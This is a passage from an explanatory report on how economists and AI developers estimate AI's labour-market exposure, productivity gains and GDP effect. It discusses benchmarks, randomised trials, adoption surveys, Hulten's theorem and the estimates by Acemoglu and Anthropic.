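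The measure also depends on ratings made in 2023. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that about 44% of tasks fall below the β cut-off and so score zero, however often people use Claude for them. So far this has had little effect, because tasks that the 2023 raters considered infeasible account for only 3% of Claude usage. But the filter makes the 2023 ratings look better than they are. Mouchel and colleagues found that, among the tasks marked as feasible, those ratings were barely better than chance at separating the tasks people use Claude for from the rest. They scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the seven newer models together scored between 0.64 and 0.67.

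Claude is also only one product, and its users do a lot of coding. When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their ratings to match Claude usage, the highest-paid fifth of workers went from 3.9 times as exposed as the lowest-paid fifth to 4.9 times. Using the adjusted scores therefore puts more of the dollar total in well-paid jobs. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) repeated one labour-market estimate with usage records from different platforms and dates. The estimate was positive with records of consumer Claude chats from December 2024 and negative with records from February 2026, although only the negative result was clearly different from zero.

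### Testing AI on real assignments

Giving AI the work and marking the result is slower and more expensive, but it measures what AI can do instead of relying on a guess. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI chose 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wages from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the average task would take an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess from the style.

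The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. Matching an expert is a much stricter standard than halving the time a task takes. But the conditions were easier than in an office. Each task came with full instructions and all the necessary files, and the model had no colleagues to deal with and only one deliverable to produce. The models did worse when the team gave them less context. The 47.6% figure is also out of date, because companies have since released several generations of models. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

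Another test from the same month gave a very different result. In the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of projects to the standard of a paid professional. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's page on the index, the projects total over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. The average project is therefore about 25 hours of work, worth close to $600.

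Both tests used real work and asked whether AI's version was at least as good as a professional's, yet the scores differ by a factor of almost 20. The freelance projects are longer and involve a lot of drawing, 3D modelling, video and sound, which AI was weak at then. GDPval has more of the documents, slides and spreadsheets common in office jobs. Neither sample represents the whole economy, so multiplying either score by a wage bill would be a mistake. Workers in the 44 GDPval occupations earn $3 trillion a year in total, but the 47.6% score doesn't mean AI could do 47.6% of that work, because someone would still have to find the roughly half that had gone wrong.

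The freelance scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, or 38 of the 240 projects, up from six when the index launched. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The models may not account for all of the gain, because the developers had also improved the working conditions, giving each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts. Quality was still uneven. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture and a malformed 3D model that didn't match it.

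The developers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and more than doubled the score of Opus 4.8, though it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges. This matters for exposure scores too, because AI models do much of the rating in the studies above, using a one-line description of each task and without seeing any finished work.

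Some newer tests are harder. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, tested models on demanding work in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and the best scored 12%. They consider it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models pay off. They may be right about revenue, but estimating how much of the national wage bill AI could cover requires tasks that resemble the work of the whole national workforce, including industries they deliberately left out, such as insurance and real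 estate.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software. The best models had a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025, and newer ones can manage much longer tasks. But a model can't necessarily do every job made up of tasks shorter than its time horizon. In the Remote Labor Index, models' success rate didn't fall as projects got longer, and they still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Length predicts difficulty well in coding but badly across the wider range of freelance work. A 50% success rate is also too low for most employers unless checking the work costs little.

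### How far raters and indices agree

Exposure scores depend on judgement, so it matters whether different raters agree. Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of their human raters. The two sets matched for 80.8% of tasks on whether a task was directly exposed, meaning that a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes. About 75% would have matched by chance, because GPT-4 and the human raters each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave the label to only about a third of the tasks that people had marked as directly exposed. On the full three-way label, agreement was 66%. GPT-4's own labels changed for about a quarter of tasks when the team gave it a second version of the rubric.

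The human labels are uncertain too. The raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed the output of earlier OpenAI models, and the team acknowledges that the raters knew little about many of the occupations. Even experts judging finished work sometimes disagree. In GDPval, two professionals from the same field agreed on which product was better 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time.

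When AI models do the rating, the choice of model can greatly change the results. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models the same rubric and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation, with a time saving of 25% as the threshold. The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models' rankings of jobs by exposure were much more similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). Running the same model twice made little difference, but switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings about as much as switching companies.

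A correct ranking of occupations is enough for researchers who only compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones. A dollar estimate also depends on the scores themselves, because it multiplies pay by the score. Two models could rank every occupation identically and still produce one total several times larger than the other.

The disagreement is sometimes smaller. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models from different developers applied one rubric to about 18,000 tasks, and their average scores were 29, 30 and 34. But *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Yin and colleagues in which three newer models used the original 2023 rubric and their average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. More detailed instructions might explain some of the contrast. When Mouchel and colleagues removed the evidence, job details and step-by-step method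 from their prompt, the average score of their seven models rose from 0.31 to 0.47.

Different indices also agree less than they seem to. The scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* have a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 β scores, but the correlation falls to about 0.4 when physical tasks are filtered out. Much of the agreement is therefore that chatbots can't do physical work such as laying bricks or lifting patients. The two indices often differ about which office tasks are the most exposed, and office work accounts for most of the dollars in these estimates. Lund and colleagues also cite a comparison by Frank and colleagues, which found that exposure measures from the past decade were only weakly correlated with one another and that some pointed in opposite directions.

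### What task lists leave out

All the rating methods assume that a job is the sum of the tasks on its list. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, which would invalidate most of their analysis. A project manager's list might include scheduling meetings, tracking budgets and writing reports, but it is less likely to include noticing that two teams have misunderstood each other or knowing which client will accept a delay. AI could do every listed task well, and the manager would still have to do this unlisted work, which the rest of the job depends on.

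The order of tasks can also matter. If AI prepares an estimate in a minute but the next step waits for a site visit, the customer gets the quote no sooner. Raters who judge tasks one at a time miss this delay. They also struggle with tasks in which several people have to change their habits, such as meetings and negotiations, and with work where rules or custom require a person to decide. Eloundou and colleagues report that human raters and GPT-4 tended to disagree about both kinds of work. A rater may believe that AI can write a sound medical opinion but not know whether to count the task, because a doctor has to sign it.

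One-line task descriptions also leave out context, such as which files are missing, which customer is angry and what the boss meant. In a real job, finding these things out can take longer than the task itself, which may be why the models in GDPval did worse when they started with less information.

These omissions matter most in jobs that combine judgement with routine work. In the replication that Lund and colleagues describe, the three newer models' ratings differed most for supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Managers' pay is a large part of the wage bill, so the least reliable ratings are for some of the occupations that most affect the dollar total.

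### Why ratings age quickly

Eloundou and colleagues set up their rubric when ChatGPT ran on models that came before GPT-4. Researchers still use the scores, both in one of the two MIT estimates and in the filter for Anthropic's observed exposure. To show how much AI has improved since, Lund and colleagues cite Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on which the best models had risen 26% above GPT-4 by the time Lund and colleagues wrote. The index's units are arbitrary, so the 26% doesn't measure how many more tasks AI can do. The Remote Labor Index shows the pace more concretely, since the best score on it rose more than sixfold in about nine months.

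The jobs change too. The Department of Labor's contractors have added, dropped and re-rated tasks in every quarterly update of the O*NET database since 2023, but it still has no separate category for workers who label training data for AI.

In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argued that exposure scores quickly lose validity and that policymakers should treat them accordingly. A scheduled program adds new evidence to their own index and publishes dated versions, so anyone can compare releases task by task. An update doesn't necessarily raise the scores. Mouchel and colleagues assumed a far more capable AI system than Eloundou and colleagues did, yet their adjusted score for general paediatricians is 0.05, down from 0.48.

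## Time saved, running costs and adoption

The basic sum assumes that AI removes all the time spent on an exposed task, costs nothing and is already in use everywhere. In the toy economy, more plausible assumptions reduce the $5.15 million of exposed labour value to about $0.6 million.

### Early experiments on time saved

Economists first measured time savings from AI tools that completed a programmer's code or answered questions in a chat window. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises the best-known results. Noy and Zhang found large time savings on professional writing tasks, mostly among less skilled workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI made customer-support agents 14% to 15% more productive on average, and novices 34%. In a randomised trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished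 a task 56% faster. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues, software developers produced 26% more with AI.

These percentages measure different things. A support agent who resolves 15% more problems an hour spends about 13% less time on each one, and a calculation of time saved should use the 13%.

Measures of speed can also miss mistakes. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants using an AI model worked 25% faster than those without it on tasks that suited the model. On a task just beyond its ability, they were also faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

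METR, the group that measures models' time horizons, found that AI slowed programmers down when they worked on their own projects. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 developers with 246 tasks in software they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

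METR's estimate of a 19% slowdown has a confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, of 2% to 39%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the tasks were averaged. Each task was done only once, with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The data are compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

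For dollar estimates, the developers' mistaken belief may matter more than the slowdown, because many figures on time saved come from asking people.

### Trials with newer agents

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers used agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero.

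METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Some developers couldn't say how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

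Surveys reach the enthusiasts whom the trial missed, but they again rely on what people believe about their own productivity, which can be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of that increase of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result.

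Outside programming, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. The researchers work at Figma, a design software company, and tested its AI tool. Everyone made the same three changes to a social media app, and a moderator stopped the clock only when the result matched the target. Among people who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Most of the gain went to the product managers. The designers saved no significant amount of time overall, and the tool sped them up only on the most complex task. This matters for the dollar total because the exposure sum values designers' time at designers' wages.

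*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on two focus days in industry, where an agent didn't help robotics developers complete more tasks, work faster or produce solutions that functioned better. Developers with an agent matched or beat those without one on both days at only one task, which involved highly repetitive code. The researchers put much of this down to inexperience with agents, and the gap in code quality and readability did narrow by the second day.

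The largest gains come from company records, which give a weaker comparison because workers choose how much to use AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output of pull requests (proposed code changes). Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. After removing changes that affected all developers alike, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. If hours stayed constant, that would mean about 32% less time per pull request.

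Gains varied widely by user and project. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be because more productive people use more AI. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is uncertain. The smaller gain in older codebases fits METR's 2025 result, since its developers all worked on mature projects.

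### Checking and correction

All the extra code needed reviewing. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewers filled most of the gap. Developers didn't undo more changes than before, so the drop in human checking may have done no harm, but undone changes are a crude measure of quality.

Leaving out the time people spend checking AI's work can make a modest saving look enormous. OpenAI's researchers found that models could complete the tasks in GDPval, their test of professional work, about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), those figures count only the model's running time and price, not the human input that a real job needs. Patwardhan and colleagues also modelled a workflow in which an expert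 reviews the AI's draft, asks for another if it isn't good enough, and does the job by hand if necessary. Lijo reports that GPT-5 then makes the expert 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, which saves 11% to 28% of the time.

He also calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, which means reviewing a draft takes about 28% as long as doing the work. A job that takes an expert ten hours by hand would then take 2.8 hours to check. If four drafts in ten are good enough and the expert redoes the rest, the average job takes 2.8 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.8 hours, which saves 12%. If a better model gets eight drafts in ten right, the average falls to 4.8 hours. Even a perfect model can't bring it below 2.8 hours unless the expert spends less time checking.

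How much less depends on what a mistake costs. In Lijo's model of checking, a sensible worker spends

checking time = κ × ln(q / q†)

on each draft, where q is the share of drafts with a serious error, κ is the average time needed to find an error, and q† is the error rate below which checking doesn't pay. The threshold q† equals κ divided by the difference between the cost of a missed error and the cost of fixing one caught in time. If it takes five minutes to find an error, ten to fix it and ten hours to clean up after a missed one, the threshold is 0.85%. The worker should then check for about 12 minutes when one draft in ten is wrong, and for less than a minute when one in a hundred is.

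Under these assumptions, a better model saves time without making the finished work any more accurate, until its error rate drops below 0.85%. By Lijo's calculation, proving that it has dropped that low would require auditing 352 drafts of the same kind of work and finding no errors.

Workers who trust AI too much look more productive than they are. In the same example, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes more to the extra mistakes than the checking would have taken. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers instead of people. When he told a reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. People may behave differently, but the consultants in Dell'Acqua's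 experiment also worked faster and made more mistakes.

Timing only the initial task can miss drawbacks that appear later. In the user study *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), coding agents helped people complete their initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code, and the participants were no better at extending it afterwards.

### When building an AI system pays

An employer also has to decide whether the time saved is worth the price of the AI. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, worked this out for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 work tasks that depend on looking at things, such as inspecting products for damage, and asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of building, maintaining and running a system that accurate. A task passes the test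 if

cost of the AI system over five years < cost of the workers' time on the task over five years.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. That time is worth about $14,000 a year in wages, or about $95,000 over five years after adding benefits and discounting later years. They put the engineering cost of a typical system at $1,765,000 up front plus $242,840 a year, or about $2.9 million over the same period. At those figures, a firm would need about 150 bakers to recover the engineering cost, not counting data or computing.

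Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming. The researchers found that firms would profit from automating tasks that make up 23% of that pay, or about 0.4% of all pay. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised the 23% to at most 33%. Assuming free data, free computing and a small engineering team together raised it to 49%. Automation is often unprofitable because many firms have so few people doing any one vision task that even a cheap system costs more than their time.

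*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a successor study by much of the same group, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. It finds that if each firm builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for only 10.8% of vision-task pay. That figure rises to 96.7% if all the firms in a narrowly defined industry share a system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy shares one.

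The 23% therefore shouldn't be multiplied by estimates for chatbots and office agents, whose developers already spread the cost of a model over millions of customers. On development costs, language models are much closer to the 99.6% case. But each firm still has to connect the model to its own records, decide who can see what, and train its staff. The shared-system result is a best case for spreading such costs and may be too optimistic for small firms.

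### What agents cost to run

For ordinary chatbot use, running costs are small compared with wages. Agents can cost far more because they work through long jobs in many steps, and AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. In a study by He and colleagues, one company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer grew only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so Claude Code's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

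A firm's AI bill can rise even as tokens get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that computing costs fall by 22% a year, but a firm that uses twenty times as much computing still pays more. An agent also sends much of its earlier work back to the model at every step. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found that the median agent call in records from the software company JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. They also report that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months.

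The toy economy's engineers earn $10,000 a month, so an $856 bill pays for itself if AI saves them about 9% of their working time. The gains that He and colleagues measured are well above that. But Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and found that when an engineer's token use doubled, saved code changes rose by only about 10%. If output were worth exactly what the engineer earns, doubling the $856 bill would add about $1,000 of work for another $856, and doubling it again would lose money.

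This rough calculation combines data from two companies, and code changes are a poor measure of output. They miss the research, analysis and planning that JetBrains staff also did with agents. Still, the calculation suggests that the cost of AI for heavy users is now large enough to include in the estimates.

### How adoption follows potential

McKinsey's early and late adoption paths allow for development time, costs and obstacles such as labour laws. McKinsey applies a cost condition similar to Svanberg's test as prices change over time.

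Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. A common version is

adopted share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is the year, m is the year when adoption reaches half, and k sets the speed. If adoption takes ten years to go from 10% to 90%, k is about 0.44. With a midpoint in 2030, adoption that year is 50%. Moving the midpoint to 2032 cuts it to 29%, so two estimators who differ by two years on the timing would publish very different totals for 2030. McKinsey's paths are more detailed than this, but they are just as sensitive. According to Svanberg and colleagues, an earlier McKinsey report put AI adoption anywhere between 4% and 55%.

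### How much businesses and workers use AI

About one in five American businesses uses AI, according to official figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, as reported by TechInformed, puts the share at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had predicted.

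Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers in AI-using firms is higher than the share of firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its employees. Older figures aren't directly comparable because, until November 2025, the bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and since then it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

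A firm counts as an AI user however little it uses the technology, so hours are a better guide to labour value. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports a national survey of workers by Bick, Blandin and Deming. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. It assisted 6.3% of all work hours, and workers estimated that it had saved them 2.2% of work hours.

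AI-assisted work took 6.3 of every 100 work hours, and using AI saved another 2.2. If that work would have taken 8.5 hours without AI, AI cut the time by about 26%. The savings are worth about $240 billion a year at the average wage, or 2.2% of the $10.8 trillion national wage bill. That is a small fraction of every full-adoption total except perhaps the lowest. It also depends on workers' own estimates of time saved, and METR's developers badly misjudged theirs.

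The share of hours saved has risen slowly, from 1.6% in late 2024. At the recent pace of 0.4 percentage points a year, it would reach about 4% by the end of 2030. McKinsey's midpoint for 2030 has 27% of hours automated. Roughly half of the dollar value comes from generative AI, which is about 13% of hours if pay is evenly spread. Adoption could speed up, as it does early in an S-curve, but it would have to speed up a great deal to reach 13%.

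*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed results from the same survey, which asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did and which of those they used AI for. It describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70%. People doing nearly the same work often differed in whether they used AI at all. Experienced users applied it to more tasks, which suggests that workers will use it for more as they gain experience.

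Exposure scores were a weak guide to adoption, explaining between 5% and 53% of the differences between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers tended to use AI less than expected from their scores, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. In the toy economy, the clerks' half of the exposed value would therefore take longer to realise than the engineers' half.

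Bick and colleagues also question the chat records that some estimates use instead of ratings. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to occupations employing only 2.4% of workers. A classifier given only the conversation can't distinguish a lawyer editing a contract from a scientist editing a paper, so it labels both as editing. Estimates that multiply such records by wages may therefore assign the savings to the wrong occupations.

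### The toy economy after the discounts

Suppose employers use AI for half of the toy economy's exposed work, AI cuts the time that work takes by 30%, and the AI costs a quarter of what the saved time is worth.

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed labour value | | $5.15 million |
| Exposed work done with AI | × 50% | $2.58 million |
| Time saved on that work | × 30% | $0.77 million |
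| Left after paying for the AI | × 75% | $0.58 million |

The result is 11% of the exposed value and about 4% of the wage bill. The 30% time saving is close to the 26% implied by the worker survey and the 32% from He and colleagues, and higher than the saving in the Figma trial. The 50% adoption rate is a guess about the future. If 38% of American hours were exposed, as in the toy economy, the 6.3% of hours that people now work with AI would be only about 17% of the exposed hours. With 17% adoption and a 26% time saving, the toy economy's total is about $0.23 million before the cost of the AI.

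The one-quarter deduction for costs is an average over very different jobs. A clerk who saves 30% of the time spent on exposed tasks frees about $600 of work a month, so a $30 subscription takes 5% of the saving. An engineer frees $1,200 a month by the same calculation, and an $856 agent bill would take 71% of it. Engineers who use agents that heavily probably save more than 30%, but their savings and costs are also the hardest to measure.

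Multiplying averages can also make the total too low. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on half of the exposed work and 10% on the other half, for an average of 30%. If employers adopt it only for the first half, they save 25% of the exposed value, or $1.29 million before costs. Multiplying the 30% average by 50% adoption gives only 15%, or $0.77 million.

Before applying these discounts to a published figure, an estimator has to check whether its exposure scores already include any of them. Applying them directly to Cognizant's $4.5 trillion would give about $0.5 trillion. But Cognizant seems to count a partly or mostly assistable task at only 60% to 70% of its value, so applying the 30% would discount the same work twice. Giving those tasks full credit first brings the figure to about $0.7 trillion.

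## From labour savings to GDP

The toy economy's employers save $0.58 million a year after paying for the AI. Economists use Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, to convert a saving like that into a change in GDP. Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth use some version of it, yet they range from less than 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

### Hulten's theorem

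Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It rises when an economy gets more out of the same workers and machines. Under Hulten's theorem, a small efficiency gain in one activity raises the whole economy's TFP by

gain in TFP = (spending on the activity ÷ GDP) × efficiency gain in the activity

and the gains from separate activities add up. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example that runs in the opposite direction. If a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10% less productive, total output falls by one fiftieth, or 2%.

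The loss is no bigger than that because producers can make up for lower productivity by buying more inputs at current prices. If a mill's looms become 10% less productive, the owner needs roughly 10% more labour and machinery to weave the same cloth, and the economy gives up whatever those inputs would have made elsewhere. Conversely, an efficiency gain frees inputs. Economists don't need to know where the freed workers go, because their wages roughly equal what their work is worth to another employer.

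This reasoning holds only if the change is small and the economy is efficient, meaning that wages and prices reflect what things are worth and people who lose one job find another. If AI cut the time that bookkeeping takes by 90%, bookkeeping's share of spending might change, and the formula doesn't specify whether to use the old share or the new one.

When economists apply the theorem to whole industries, they weight each industry by its total sales, including sales to other firms, divided by GDP. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) explains that these weights add up to more than 1 because a gain in one industry also lowers costs for the firms that buy from it. Wage-based estimates mostly avoid this complication because they count each hour's pay only once.

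### The toy economy's GDP

Suppose wages make up 60% of the toy economy's income. Its $13.5 million wage bill then implies a GDP of $22.5 million, and the $0.58 million net saving is 2.6% of that. Multiplying the shares gives the same answer:

38% of pay exposed × 50% adopted × 30% of time saved × 75% left after AI costs × 60% labour share = 2.6%

The calculation includes the labour share because the other factors give the saving as a share of pay, and pay is only part of GDP. Leaving out the labour share would raise the result to 4.3%.

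The 2.6% is a one-off rise in the level of GDP. If it takes ten years to happen, GDP growth is about 0.26 percentage points a year higher during that decade and then returns to its old rate. Some forecasters publish the ten-year total and others the yearly rate, so a reader who compares the two directly can be wrong by a factor of ten.

The result also depends on what the freed workers do. If only half of the freed time goes into work worth their old wages, the gain falls to 0.9%, because the AI costs the same either way. But the deduction for AI is too large if part of its price is profit. Profit is income to somebody in the economy, so it belongs in GDP. The deduction should cover only resources that could have produced something else, such as electricity and engineers' time.

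### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known application of the theorem to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. He concluded that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024) set out the four factors behind this estimate in *AI and Growth*.

| Factor | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
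| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to hand to AI | 23% | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saved on them | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of the cost of exposed work | 57% | 0.70% |

The 19.9% comes from the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and there is a good case that it is too low. Besides judging time savings, they graded how much of each task AI could complete at high quality. For convenience, they scored the grades in five bands: 0 for none of the task, 0.25 for up to 50%, 0.5 for 50% to 90%, 0.75 for 90% to 99%, and 1 for all of it. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Acemoglu read these scores as percentages.

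On that reading, AI appears able to do exactly half of a task in the middle band. Acemoglu counted only tasks above half, so he dropped the entire band, even though it is defined as tasks where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. Arnon counts those tasks at 70% and gets an exposed share of 40%. Using the original scores as weights gives 38%. With 40% in the first row of the table, the final product doubles to about 1.4%.

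The 23% has the largest effect on the total. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision and is a poor guide to chatbots, as the previous section explained. Replacing it with 50%, as Aghion and Bunel do, raises Acemoglu's total to 1.5%, and treating every exposed task as profitable to automate raises it to 3.1%.

The 27% is the average of the gains in two early experiments, 40% on writing tasks and 14% in customer support. Acemoglu left out the trial in which programmers worked 56% faster, because its task was so narrow. The 27% dates from 2023, but it is still close to more recent estimates. The worker survey and company records in the previous section, which both run into 2026, imply savings of about 26% and 32%.

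The product in the table is slightly higher than Acemoglu's published result of 0.66%. The abstract of his first draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71%. If the other three factors stayed the same, the published figure implies a labour share of about 53%.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high. The early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success. Other work, such as deciding how to treat a patient with several illnesses, depends heavily on context and offers no objective result to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers his estimate to less than 0.53%.

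The effect on GDP is larger than the effect on TFP, because more productive workers make it worthwhile for firms to invest in more equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts Acemoglu's GDP estimate at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. Dividing the TFP gain by the labour share, a common rule of thumb, gives 1.2%. In an economy of $30.8 trillion, Acemoglu's range is worth about $340 billion to $490 billion a year by the end of the ten years, or roughly a tenth of Cognizant's $4.5 trillion.

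### Anthropic's estimate

In November 2025, Anthropic applied the same theorem to records of how people use Claude and estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years. That is about equal to the total annual growth rate since 2019. The corresponding gain in TFP is about 1.1 points a year.

The researchers sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude's consumer service. Claude estimated from each transcript how long the work would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. It estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and that AI cut the time by about 80%. The researchers matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the median estimate for each task. They also asked Claude how workers in each occupation divide their time. For example, it estimated that programmers spend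 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.

They then weighted each task's gain by the time spent on the task and by the occupation's share of the national wage bill. They assumed no gain for tasks that weren't in the sample. Software developers accounted for 19% of the total gain, and general and operations managers for about 6%.

The yearly figure also assumes that every American employer adopts AI for all of these tasks within ten years, and that AI models don't improve in that time. Anthropic described the result as an exercise based on current use rather than a prediction, and thought it might turn out to be a rough lower bound because models will improve.

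Claude was estimating the value of its own help, and Anthropic sells Claude, so it is important to check the estimates. In one check, the researchers reworded the question and asked it again for 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation, which suggests that Claude's estimates were consistent but not necessarily accurate.

A stricter check used 1,000 software tickets (written descriptions of a bug to fix or a feature to build) from open-source projects that recorded how long each job took. The developers' own forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the actual times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 after reading only each ticket's title and description, whereas the developers knew the project's code and history. On a second measure, which compares the logarithms of the times, Claude did noticeably worse, scoring 0.46 against the developers'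 0.67. It overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones, and giving it ten worked examples didn't help much.

This is respectable for a model with so little information. But the tickets test only the estimate of how long work takes without AI, and they cover only software. The correlation also measures how well Claude puts jobs in order of length, so its times can still be wrong on average, and Anthropic found that Claude tended to guess too high. If Claude estimates that a task takes 90 minutes without AI when it really takes an hour, and the person finished it in 18 minutes with AI, the saving is 70% instead of 80%.

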